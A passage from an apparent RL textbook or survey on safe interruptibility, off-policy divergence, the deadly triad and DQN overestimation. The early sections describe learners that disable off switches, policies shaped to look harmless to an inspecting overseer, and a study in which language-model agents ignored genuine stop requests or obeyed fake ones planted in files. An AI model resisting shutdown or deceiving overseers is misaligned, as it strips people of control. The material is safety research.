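Leike and colleagues attributed these results to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this division doesn't predict how an agent will behave. Their model, the *modified-action Markov decision process*, covers human overrides, the whisky, faulty motors and errors from compressing a policy to fit small hardware. It adds one function to an ordinary Markov decision process, P_A(a|π,s), which is the probability that the agent executes action a in state s if its policy is π. They call π the *virtual policy* and the resulting behaviour the *empirical policy*. The two are the same when nothing modifies the agent's actions.

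Sarsa's update needs a next action, and the model allows two choices. *Virtual Sarsa* draws the next action from the virtual policy, as Safe-Sarsa does, while *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the agent executed.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both converge to the optimal values of the unmodified task, as long as the executed actions still cover every state and action. Empirical Sarsa converges to values that account for the modifications if such a solution exists, which it doesn't for some problems. They also tested evolution strategies, which don't use action values. These methods run slightly different versions of the policy for whole episodes and shift its parameters towards the versions that earned more, so anything that affects the total reward affects the result.

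They repeated the two gridworld tests with these four methods, using 15 runs of 100 million steps each. To make learning easier, they shrank the whisky grid and biased the drunken moves away from the goal.

| Method | Next action in the update | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest value | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | A draw from the agent's policy | No | Yes |
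| Empirical Sarsa | The one the agent executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None, only the episode's total reward | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa's off-switch result is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Its probability of disabling the switch rose near the end of training, and individual runs alternated between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt think this was probably instability from a fixed learning rate.

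Part of their correction depends on how "on-policy" is defined. They count Virtual Sarsa as on-policy because it draws the next action from the policy it is training. But once something overrides that policy, the data comes from a different policy than the one whose value Virtual Sarsa estimates. If "on-policy" means that these two policies match, Virtual Sarsa becomes off-policy, and the old division still fits the table.

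On-policy methods also differ from one another in ways this division doesn't capture. In a further test, a supervisor judged the agent by simulating it, and Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies settled on different behaviour. Empirical Sarsa accounts for possible overrides of its later actions but chooses its current action as if it will be carried out. It can therefore learn to avoid states where overrides happen, for example by disabling an off switch. Evolution strategies can also learn to change the policy itself so that it doesn't trigger the override, for example by making a network look harmless to an overseer who inspects it.

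### Ignoring overrides means ignoring damage

None of the four methods produces an agent that passes both tests. Some of the agents leave the off switch alone but drink the whisky, and the others avoid the whisky but disable the switch. In both tests the agent chose one action and executed another, and nothing in the update distinguishes a supervisor's override from damage the agent did to itself.

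The same would happen to a robot that can wear out its own steering. Suppose that after rough driving, the robot goes straight half the times it tries to turn left, and the log records those actions as "straight". Q-learning will compute values as if the robot could still turn left whenever it chose to, so the damage won't lower the value it learns for rough driving.

Langlois and Everitt point out that, for some problems, the designer can avoid this by choosing which action to record. Q-learning ignores a modification if the log records the executed action, as it does with random moves beside the cliff, and treats it as part of the environment if the log records the chosen action, as it does with slips. An engineer could therefore log executed actions during human overrides and chosen actions when the steering fails. In the whisky test, logging the chosen action would show that "right" moves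 a drunken agent to the right only about a third of the time, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the flask.

This method requires the engineer to know in advance which changes the agent should ignore, and the system must distinguish them from other changes as they happen. The method also fails if the override depends on more than the agent's choice in the current state. For instance, an ordinary environment can't include a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the robot act.

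Engineers face a similar choice with safety filters, which check each action of a deep reinforcement learning agent and replace the unsafe ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compared filters that form part of the environment with filters built into the policy. They proved that under mild assumptions the optimal values are the same either way, but the training differs. These filters map many unsafe actions to the same safe one. If the speed limit is 1, proposals of 1.5 and 3 produce the same motion and the same reward, so the agent gets no sign that 1.5 was closer to the limit. In their experiments, this loss of information did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, although extra penalty terms let that version match or outperform the other in a range of environments.

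A common remedy is to penalise the agent when the filter blocks an action. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that such a penalty improved training on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. The penalty gives the agent an incentive to avoid being blocked, which is useful if the filter blocks only unsafe actions and the agent can't tamper with it. Penalising the agent when someone uses its off switch would teach it to avoid the people who operate the switch.

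### Several learners at once

Interruptions can also affect agents that nobody interrupted. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car learns to follow closely, which brings a small penalty but keeps the traffic moving. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, he doesn't dare to because Bob's car is too close.

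El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that Q-learning avoids this bias if every agent observes everyone's actions and learns values for combinations of them. It doesn't avoid the bias if each agent learns values only for its own actions. Suppose two agents each choose action 0 or 1, and earn 1 point if their choices match and nothing otherwise. If a human keeps pushing one agent towards action 1, the other agent's value for action 0 falls, although its own log shows no sign of an interruption.

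One solution is to flag every step on which anyone interrupted any agent and delete those steps before learning. Deleting data is risky in general. If engineers removed every step that led to a particular state, the agents would learn as if they could never reach that state. Deleting interrupted steps works here because the interruption comes before the outcome and doesn't depend on it.

### Where the guarantees stop

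All the convergence proofs for Q-learning and the Sarsa variants assume a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment but that no computer could run. With a neural network, extra data from states that interruptions lead to can also change the agent's values for other states. El Mhamdi and colleagues do not resolve this case, but suggest that a replay buffer could favour steps from long uninterrupted stretches. The Rainbow result shows that a small network can behave as the theory predicts on a tiny grid.

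The interruption also has to replace the agent's chosen action with another one. If a human picks up the warehouse robot or cuts its power, there is no substitute action to record. The log contains "carry box" followed by no reward, so Q-learning lowers the value of carrying, just as Sarsa does. The human in Orseau and Armstrong's own story intervenes this way, so their method protects the robot's value estimates only if the shutdown becomes a command that the robot carries out.

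For some interruptions, indifference is the wrong goal. If a robot shuts down at 2 am every night, it should finish its work or reach a good stopping point beforehand. A robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it would start an hour-long job at 1:55. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. They also leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safely interruptible. The results for A2C and evolution strategies suggest that such methods aren't safely interruptible by default.

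### Tests with newer agents

An override can leave an agent in trouble when it regains control, even if the agent learns nothing harmful from the override. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated drones in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. They trained a PPO policy with a memory of recent steps to fly between ten moving obstacles, while a supervisor sometimes took over for up to two seconds. They excluded the supervisor's steps from the actor's update so that the policy got no credit or blame for actions it proposed but didn't execute. But the critic still learned from those steps, and the returns for earlier actions included rewards from the takeover. The policy could therefore have learned to seek or avoid takeovers, but the experiment didn't measure this.

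Instead, Conrad and colleagues ran pairs of flights that were identical except for an interruption. In 15% of the pairs, the interrupted drone crashed after it regained control and the other one didn't. In 23%, only the uninterrupted drone completed its mission. (They left out crashes during the takeover and within 1.5 seconds of its end, to avoid blaming the policy for the supervisor's mistakes.)

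Part of the cause was the policy's memory, which held the results of actions the policy hadn't chosen. When the researchers copied that memory into an undisturbed flight, collisions rose by 4.6%, even though the drone's position was unchanged. Wiping the memory at the handover made things worse, because it erased useful information about traffic. Giving the network a record of when a supervisor had replaced its action, and what action it had proposed, helped more. Three designs that used this information cut the two failure rates to 4–6% and 7–14%. With a human operator, across 40 flights per design, the share of lost missions fell from about 65% to 21–25%.

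For language-model agents, an interruption is often a message. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents built on six models and changed the instructions halfway through a task. Even capable agents often kept relying on assumptions from the old instructions.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded coding sessions and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from the real operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions from real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the second benchmark. Some models kept working even after confirming that the request was genuine, for instance because they had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

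The ability to check made a large difference. Without it, Qwen's rate on the second benchmark was 47.5%, and Fable 5's was 23% instead of zero. But readiness to stop is also risky when a model can't tell who is asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones that the researchers hid in files and query results.

Orseau and Armstrong's theory offers no guarantee in these cases, because the agent receives the message as an observation and decides how to respond. The equivalent of their override would be a controller that stops executing the model's commands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends mechanisms of this kind, which work outside the agent's reasoning and which it can't tamper with. They can stop an agent that ignores messages. But if developers later train the agent on the interrupted sessions,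 what it learns about interruptions will again depend on which actions and rewards the update includes.

Biyani and colleagues also note that their test measures only what an agent does after it receives a request. An agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as fully compliant.

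## Why value estimates can diverge on off-policy data

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa no longer apply once states share parameters. If the data is also off-policy, the estimates can grow without limit, even in a task where every reward is zero.

### Two states and one parameter

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy devised an example with two states. In its simplest form, the first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The learner has a single parameter w and estimates the values as w and 2w, so w = 0 makes both estimates correct.

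Suppose w starts at 10 and γ is 0.9, which makes the estimates 10 and 20. When the agent moves from the first state to the second, the target is 0.9 · 20 = 18. The first state looks undervalued, so the learner raises w. But this also raises the estimate for the second state, and the next target is higher still. The update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

With a learning rate η of 0.1, w grows by 8% per update and is about 2,200 times its original size after 100 updates. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth. Whenever γ is above 0.5, every update of the first state moves w further from zero.

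Updating the second state pulls w back, because its target of 2γw is lower than its estimate of 2w:

$$w \leftarrow w - 4\eta\,(1 - \gamma)\,w$$

With the same numbers, each update to the second state shrinks w by 4%, half as much as an update to the first state increases it. At small learning rates, w therefore shrinks overall only if the learner updates the second state more than twice as often as the first. If it updates both equally often, w still grows by about 3.7% per pair of updates.

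On-policy data easily meets this requirement. The agent enters the second state once and stays there, so a log of 1,000 steps produces one update for the first state and 999 for the second.

Off-policy data may not meet this condition. Suppose the second state also has an action that leads back to the first. The behaviour policy nearly always takes this action, and the target policy never does. The agent then spends about half its time in each state. The learner has to discard most steps from the second state because the target policy would never take them. Even if it gives the remaining steps extra weight to compensate, the two states count about equally, and w diverges.

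### Why on-policy data is stable

The same reasoning extends to any number of states if the approximation is *linear*, meaning that each value is a weighted sum of the state's features φ(s). Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, write the temporal-difference update as

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(b_t - A_t w), \qquad A_t = \phi(s)\big[\phi(s) - \gamma\,\phi(s')\big]^{\top}, \qquad b_t = r\,\phi(s)$$

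Averaged over the data, A_t becomes

$$A = \Phi^{\top} D\,(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi$$

Φ has one row of features per state, P holds the transition probabilities under the target policy, and D is a diagonal matrix with each state's share of the updates. The rewards appear only in b, so they don't affect whether the estimates converge, only the values they converge to. The examples can therefore omit rewards.

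On average, each update multiplies w by I − ηA and then adds a constant. If all eigenvalues of A have positive real parts, the estimates settle down for a small enough η. If one has a negative real part, some combination of the parameters grows without limit. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, A is the single number 0.4 − 1.2d, where d is the first state's share of the updates. A is positive only if d is below one third.

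With on-policy data, A always has the right sign. The proof looks at the matrix in the middle, D(I − γP), whose diagonal entries are positive and whose other entries are negative or zero. The updates are stable if, for every state, the sum of its row plus the sum of its column is positive. (This also requires that no feature is redundant.) The row sums are always positive. The column sum for state s is

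$$d(s) - \gamma \sum_{u} d(u)\,P(u,s)$$

The first term is how often the learner updates the value of s, and the sum is how often it uses that value in a target. In the long run, an agent enters each state as often as it leaves, so on-policy these two frequencies are equal and the column sum is (1 − γ)d(s), which is positive.

In the two-state example with equal updates, the second state gets half of the updates but supplies the target for all of them. Its column sum is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. (A negative column sum doesn't always mean divergence. The example is stable once the second state gets more than two thirds of the updates, although its column sum is then still negative.)

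Learning from data from other sources can also be stable, but this has to be checked. Schoknecht and Merke studied learners that sweep repeatedly over a fixed set of transitions from an arbitrary source, and derived sufficient conditions under which a given combination of algorithm and linear approximator converges.

The on-policy proof also covers only a fixed policy. A policy that is always greedy for the current value estimates changes as they do, and so does the distribution of states that would make the updates stable. Fairbank and Alonso, in *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, give examples of several major algorithms diverging under a greedy policy.

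### Baird's counterexample

Value estimates can diverge even without the restriction in the two-state example, where a single parameter forces the second estimate to be twice the first. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives a counterexample whose usual textbook version has seven states and eight parameters. The estimates are 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of the first six states and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh, so the learner could represent any set of values exactly.

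One of the two actions leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the first six at random. The target policy always takes the first action. The behaviour policy takes it only one time in seven, so the agent visits all seven states equally often. All rewards are zero and γ is 0.99.

Suppose that w₇ starts at 10 and every other parameter at 1. The first six estimates are then 3 and the seventh is 12. Under the target policy every state leads to the seventh, so every target is 0.99 · 12 = 11.88. Now let the learner update all seven states at once with a learning rate of 0.01, averaging over the states:

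- The first six estimates rise from 3 to about 3.13.
- The seventh estimate rises from 12 to about 12.15, because all six of the other states push up w₈, which counts double in the seventh.

Each update raises the target by more than it raises the estimates, so the gap between them widens and the parameters go to infinity for any positive learning rate.

The estimates diverge in this calculation because six sevenths of the updates go to states that the target policy would leave at once and never visit again. Noise in the data isn't the cause, since the calculation uses exact averages, and neither is a lack of parameters. On the target policy's own data, nearly all updates would go to the seventh state, where the update target is always 1% below the estimate, so the estimate would slowly fall to zero.

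### The deadly triad

Both examples combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which together are known as the *deadly triad*. The triad makes divergence possible but not inevitable. In the two-state example, removing any one of the three prevents divergence.

Without function approximation, the two states have separate table entries. If these start at 10 and 20, repeated updates of the first state raise its value only to 18, because the second state's value stays at 20. The first state's value is wrong until the learner also updates the second state, but it can't grow without bound. Some approximators that share information between states also avoid divergence. *Averagers*, such as nearest-neighbour methods, average the targets they have seen and never extrapolate beyond them. But as Sutton and colleagues point out, this seems to require storing many of the training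 examples, which parameters are supposed to avoid.

Without bootstrapping, the targets are complete returns, which are all zero here, so every update of either state moves w towards zero. Multi-step returns have part of this effect. From the first state, the n-step target is 2 · 0.9ⁿ · w. This is larger than w for up to six steps but smaller from seven steps on, at which point even the first state's updates shrink w. However, those seven or more steps have to follow the target policy, or the learner has to correct for the difference.

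Without off-policy data, the proof above applies. The cost is that the learner can't reuse old experience or learn from anyone else's.

### Nonlinear approximation

With nonlinear approximation, such as a neural network, value estimates can diverge even when the data is on-policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed an example with three states and one parameter, in which the possible sets of estimates lie along a spiral. Updates can only move the estimates along the spiral, and the direction that brings them closer to their current targets leads outwards, so the estimates diverge. The function was designed to produce this divergence and doesn't resemble a normal network.

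Nonlinearity can also help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) adds a second parameter u to the two-state example, making the estimates w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and updates both states equally often. The estimates at first seemed to diverge as before, but then fell and converged to zero.

At γ = 0.9, the updates push u up towards 3. At u = 3, the estimates are 4w and 5w, so the second is only 25% higher than the first instead of 100%. The first state's updates then raise w by less than the second state's updates lower it, so the estimates shrink. Value estimates in deep networks often rise and fall in a similar way, as van Hasselt and colleagues found.

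### Following the full gradient

The ordinary update ignores the effect of w on the target. Baird proposed the *residual gradient* method, which includes it:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\delta\,\big[\nabla V_w(s) - \gamma\,\nabla V_w(s')\big]$$

In the two-state example, the temporal-difference error δ for the first state is 0.8w and the bracketed term is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. The transition that previously raised w by 8% now lowers it by 6.4%. The method is stable with any data, and with neural networks, because it reduces a fixed measure of error.

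Gradient descent on the mean squared TD error can converge to the wrong values. Suppose that state A leads to B or C with equal probability and no reward, and that the episode then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. With γ = 1, the correct values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. These values give an error of 0.5 in size on the first step and none on the second, so the squared error averages 1/8 over the two steps. Changing B to 0.75 and C to 0.25 makes the error 0.25 in size on both steps, which lowers the average to 1/16. Minimizing the squared error therefore gives the wrong values for B and C, even when a table stores a separate value for each state.

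The squared error includes the random variation in the next state, which no estimate can remove. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains that one sampled next state gives an unbiased target, but squaring the error introduces a bias. The learner can avoid this bias by drawing two independent next states from the same state. A simulator can return to a state and sample again, but a log of a real system has only one outcome for each step. If A is actually two states that look identical to the learner, one leading to B and the other to C, a second sample doesn't help and the method still finds the wrong values. The method also tends to learn slowly.

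*Gradient temporal-difference* methods avoid double sampling by learning a second set of parameters, v, that predicts the temporal-difference error from the features. One version, TDC, makes two updates at every step:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta_v\,\big[\delta - v^{\top}\phi(s)\big]\,\phi(s)$$

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big[\delta\,\phi(s) - \gamma\,(v^{\top}\phi(s))\,\phi(s')\big]$$

With off-policy data, an importance weight multiplies both updates. The last term corrects for the effect on the target. It uses the average error for states with these features instead of the error on this one step, so chance variation doesn't bias it.

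In the two-state example, v starts at zero, so the first update of the first state still raises w by 8%. Once v has learned more than about 56% of the error, the correction outweighs the ordinary update and w starts to shrink. The convergence proofs therefore usually require v to learn much faster than w. Learning v roughly doubles the computation, and engineers have to tune a second learning rate for each problem.

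*Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023) notes that these methods no longer diverge on Baird's counterexample. But they can be very slow. In a textbook run of TDC, the quantity it minimises fell almost to zero, yet the value estimates were still off by nearly 2 after 1,000 steps.

### Reweighting the states

Sutton and colleagues took a different approach with *emphatic* temporal-difference learning, which keeps the ordinary update but changes how much each step counts. In the one-step version, each update is multiplied by an emphasis M as well as by the usual importance weight ρ:

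$$M_t = 1 + \gamma\,\rho_{t-1}\,M_{t-1}$$

Each visit in the data can be treated as the start of an imaginary run of the target policy that continues with probability γ after each step. A state's total weight is then, on average, the number of times these runs pass through it. In the two-state example with equally frequent visits, the first state gets a weight of 0.5 and the second gets 9.5. The second state's weight is therefore 19 times the first's, while stability requires only a little over twice.

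The same approach works in general. With these weights, each state's column sum equals its share of visits in the data, which is positive. The method needs only one set of parameters and one learning rate.

The drawback is high variance. In Baird's counterexample, ρ is 7 when the behaviour policy takes the target policy's action and 0 otherwise. Five of those actions in a row raise the emphasis from 1 to more than 18,000, and this happens about once in 17,000 attempts. The method converges on this problem in theory, but its updates vary so much that simulations hardly ever give consistent results.

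Emphatic temporal-difference learning does better on easier problems. Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton (2017), in *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning*, tested it on Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. It reached a lower final error than ordinary temporal-difference learning with both on-policy and off-policy data, but with off-policy data it was much slower. The ordinary method briefly reached an even lower error and then got worse.

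### Penalising large parameters

A simpler remedy is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. This replaces A with A + κI, where κ is the strength of the penalty. If the learner updates both states of the two-state example equally often, A is −0.2, so any κ above 0.2 makes the updates stable. The penalty also pulls w towards zero, which is the correct value in this example.

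In most tasks the true values aren't zero. Manek and Kolter's *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning* gives a three-state example with true values of 1, 2.2 and 1.05, which two parameters can represent almost perfectly. But for some data distributions, the learned values had a larger error than guessing zero for every state, no matter how strong the regularization penalty was.

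A weak penalty can make the parameters larger. When the three states made up 5%, 5% and 90% of the data, the matrix A had one negative eigenvalue, about −0.063. The formula for the solution divides one component by the sum of this eigenvalue and κ, the strength of the penalty. Increasing κ from 0 to 0.06 brings that sum close to zero and makes the component almost 19 times as large. The error grows without bound as κ approaches about 0.0634.

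Engineers could set κ safely above this point, but Manek and Kolter found cases where every penalty that large made the result worse than guessing zero. They also found sets of data distributions for which no single penalty worked well. This matters for agents with a replay buffer, because the distribution of their data keeps changing while κ usually stays the same.

Emphatic methods are also vulnerable. To reduce variance, some learn the emphasis with a second, regularised model. In one of Manek and Kolter's examples, such a method found the correct values without a penalty, but a penalty of about 0.0002 on the emphasis model made the error of the value estimates become very large. The error of a small neural network also rose at weak penalties, but much less. Manek and Kolter recommend testing penalties across several orders of magnitude.

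The three-state example also has a problem that better optimisation can't fix. For certain mixtures of data, A is almost impossible to invert, and the temporal-difference solution can be arbitrarily far from the true values. A stable algorithm that converges to this solution would still give useless value estimates.

### Target networks and recent theory

In the two-state example, the target rises as soon as w does. A *target network* delays this by computing the targets from an older copy of the parameters, which the learner refreshes only occasionally. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that this slows the divergence there but doesn't prevent it.

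Suppose the learner waits until w fits the frozen targets as well as possible before it refreshes the copy. If the copy holds w₀, both targets are 1.8w₀. With equal weight on the two states, the best fit is

$$w = \frac{1 \cdot 1.8\,w_0 + 2 \cdot 1.8\,w_0}{1^2 + 2^2} = 1.08\,w_0$$

So w now grows by 8% per refresh. The threshold is also unchanged, and the second state still needs more than two thirds of the updates.

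Recent theory describes the problem in terms of *contractions*. An operation is a contraction if it brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. The finite-time guarantees in Chen and Maguluri's 2026 survey depend mainly on this property. Applying the Bellman equation is a contraction if distance is measured as the largest gap in any state. In the example, it reduces the largest error from 2w₀ to 1.8w₀. But fitting the parameters to the result gives estimates of 1.08w₀ and 2.16w₀, so the largest error rises to 2.16w₀.

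The fit never increases a different kind of distance, the average squared gap weighted by how often each state appears in the data. With on-policy data, the Bellman step shrinks this distance too, so the two steps together are a contraction. With off-policy data, the Bellman step can increase this distance, and the fit can increase the distance that the Bellman step shrinks, so the combination can diverge even if the targets are frozen.

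Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) guaranteed convergence by combining a target network with a penalty and with projections that keep the parameters within a fixed range. In the two-state example, the penalty makes w shrink instead of grow. With κ = 0.3, each refresh multiplies w by 2.7/2.8 ≈ 0.96 instead of 1.08. But the guarantee may be too loose to be useful. Manek and Kolter calculated that it allows an error about 2,000 times the size of the true values in their three-state example, and about 8 times in another.

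Little has changed as of 2026. Kang holds that target networks don't resolve the problem, and Rawat lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings as a practical weakness of reinforcement learning. The stability of Q-learning with shared parameters therefore depends on the features, data and penalty used, and engineers usually can't verify it before training.

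## DQN: replay, target networks and overestimation

DQN has all three parts of the deadly triad. It estimates values with a neural network, bootstraps its targets after a single step, and learns mostly from data collected by older versions of its policy. Its estimates could in theory grow without limit, but DQN learned to play dozens of Atari 2600 games from screen pixels, and its estimates usually have a milder problem, which is that they are too high.

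### The algorithm step by step

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained the first DQN on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), they added a target network and trained a separate agent on each of 49 games. The network takes the last four screen images and outputs one value for each available action, so the agent can compare all its actions after a single pass.

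Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest value or, with probability ε, a random one. Over the first million frames, ε falls from 1 to 0.1.
2. It stores the transition (s, a, r, s') in a replay buffer that holds the latest million.
3. It draws 32 transitions from the buffer at random.
4. It computes a target y for each of them, using the target network's parameters θ⁻.
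5. It adjusts the main network's parameters θ to bring Q(s, a; θ) closer to y.
6. Every 10,000 steps, it copies θ into θ⁻.

The target is the one from Q-learning, except that its values come from the older copy:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_b Q(s', b;\, \theta^-)$$

If the episode ended with this transition, y is just r.

The agent updates its network every fourth step on a batch of 32 stored transitions, so on average it learns from each transition about eight times. Random sampling also makes each batch more varied. Consecutive frames of a game look almost the same, so 32 in a row would contain little more information than one.

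The buffer also dampens a feedback loop between the policy and its training data. Without a buffer, an agent that came to prefer moving left would get nearly all its new data from the left side of the screen, and a small change in its value estimates could then switch both the policy and the data to the right. With a million stored transitions, the mix of training data changes slowly.

However, replay makes the data more off-policy. With one update every four steps, the oldest transition in a full buffer comes from a policy 250,000 updates out of date. Mnih and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that learning from such data requires an off-policy method, which is why they chose Q-learning.

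The target network slows the kind of feedback seen in the two-state example. That feedback is a risk here because the states before and after a move look alike. The targets stay fixed for 2,500 updates between copies, so during that time the network has an ordinary prediction problem.

DQN also clips every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same learning rate works for all games. The agent then can't distinguish a 10-point reward from a 1,000-point one. With γ = 0.99, clipping also means that no true value can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

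The 2015 agent outscored the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. It trained on each game for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. When Mnih and colleagues disabled the replay buffer or the target network, the scores fell.

### Replaying some transitions more often

DQN draws every stored transition with the same probability, even if the network already predicts it well. *Prioritised replay* favours transitions with a large temporal-difference error δ. The probability of drawing transition k is

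$$p_k \propto |\delta_k|^{\alpha}$$

With α = 0, all transitions are equally likely to be sampled. With α = 1, a transition with an error of 2 is sampled four times as often as one with an error of 0.5, and with α = 2 it is sampled 16 times as often. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reports that a DQN with prioritized sampling beat one with uniform sampling on 41 of 49 games.

But the training data no longer matches how often any policy, past or present, visited each state. The learner can partly correct for this by multiplying each update by 1/(N p_k)^β, where N is the number of stored transitions. With α = 1 and a common setting of β = 0.4, the transition with the larger error still counts about 2.3 times as much per unit of error, instead of four times. Only β = 1 cancels the difference completely.

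### Why the estimates come out too high

Q-learning's target uses the highest estimate in the next state, which is often high partly by luck. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The ten estimates are right on average, but the highest averages 1.54. That average would be 1.03 with 4 actions and 1.82 with 18, the most in any of these games.

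Bootstrapping carries this error backwards. In a chain of such states without rewards, with γ = 0.99, the highest estimate in the last state is 1.54 too high on average. The targets for the state before it are therefore 0.99 · 1.54 = 1.52 too high, and taking the highest of ten noisy estimates there adds another 1.54, for a total of 3.06. After ten states the error is about 15, and in a very long chain it levels off at 154, which is more than the largest value possible in DQN's Atari games.

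The chain exaggerates, because real actions usually differ in value and errors shrink with training. But the errors don't have to be random. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, considered m actions with the same true value V* and estimates that are right on average but have a mean squared error of C. They proved that

$$\max_a Q(s,a) \ge V^*(s) + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

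For ten actions and C = 1, the highest estimate is at least 1/3 too high. It is exactly 1/3 too high when nine estimates are 1/3 too high and the other is 3 too low.

They also fitted curves to noise-free values at a few sampled states. At almost every state, the highest of ten such curves was above the true value. Curves flexible enough to pass through every sample made larger errors between the samples, which made the overestimation worse. A more flexible network therefore doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

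Overestimation does harm when it is uneven, because the agent then favours the states and actions it overrates most. If every value were too high by the same amount, the actions would keep their ranking and the policy wouldn't change. An agent that tries the overrated actions collects data that can correct the mistake, but a learner with a fixed dataset never gets this correction for actions missing from the data.

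In all 49 games, DQN's value estimates were higher than the returns its policy earned. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell just as its estimates rose sharply. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns.

### Double Q-learning

The maximum in Q-learning's target does two jobs, which becomes clear when it is written as

$$\max_b Q(s',b) = Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_b Q(s',b)\big)$$

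DQN uses the same value estimates to choose the best action and to calculate the target, so an error that makes an action look best also inflates the target.

*Double Q-learning* gives these jobs to two separately trained tables, Q₁ and Q₂. A coin flip at each step decides which table to update. The update for Q₁ is

$$Q_1(s,a) \leftarrow Q_1(s,a) + \eta\,\Big[r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s',\, \arg\max_b Q_1(s',b)\big) - Q_1(s,a)\Big]$$

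In the example with ten actions, Q₁ overestimates the action it selects by 1.54 on average. Q₂'s error for that action is independent and averages zero, so the target is correct on average.

If the actions differ in value, the target can be too low. Take two actions worth 1 and 0, with the same noise as before. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20. With two tables, Q₁ rates the worse action higher 24% of the time, so Q₂'s value for the chosen action averages 0.76. This is less than the best action is worth, but it equals what an agent would earn on average if it chose its actions with Q₁.

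DQN already has a second network, and van Hasselt, Guez and Silver used it to build *Double DQN*. The main network picks the next action and the target network supplies its value:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_b Q(s',b;\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

Nothing else changes. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median score over 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. When the games started from positions taken from human play, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%.

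However, the target network is an older copy of the main network, so the two share many errors. Right after each copy they are identical, and Double DQN is briefly the same as Q-learning. Nagarajan, White and Machado (*Deep Double Q-learning*, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of values on different batches, with each set evaluating the actions the other picked. This reduced the overestimation in 42 games and raised the overall score by 31%.

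Separating the two sets further made the estimates lower still, often too low, but it didn't improve the scores. With two entirely separate networks, the gain over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Giving each network its own replay buffer as well made performance much worse. More independence reduces the bias, but the two sets of values then share less of what they learn. (Critics in actor-critic methods such as TD3 and SAC usually take the lower of two estimates instead.)

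### Measuring the deadly triad

Both overestimation and the feedback in the two-state example push values up, so a rising estimate could be due to either or both. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues varied the parts of DQN to find out which ones matter. They combined four kinds of target, three return lengths, four network sizes and seven versions of replay, giving 336 settings. They ran each setting three times on each of 57 Atari games, or more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames each.

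They counted a run as *soft divergence* if any estimate exceeded 100 in absolute value, the limit set by the clipped rewards. This test is lenient because the values an agent can achieve are usually much smaller, so an estimate of 60 for a state worth 5 would not count as soft divergence.

No run diverged without bound. Estimates often rose above a million, but they typically came back below 100.

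The four kinds of target differ in which network picks the next action and which one supplies its value:

| Target | Picks the action | Supplies the value | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Main network | Main network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Target network | Main network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning, as in DQN | Target network | Target network | Below 33% |
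| Double Q-learning, as in Double DQN | Main network | Target network | About 10% |

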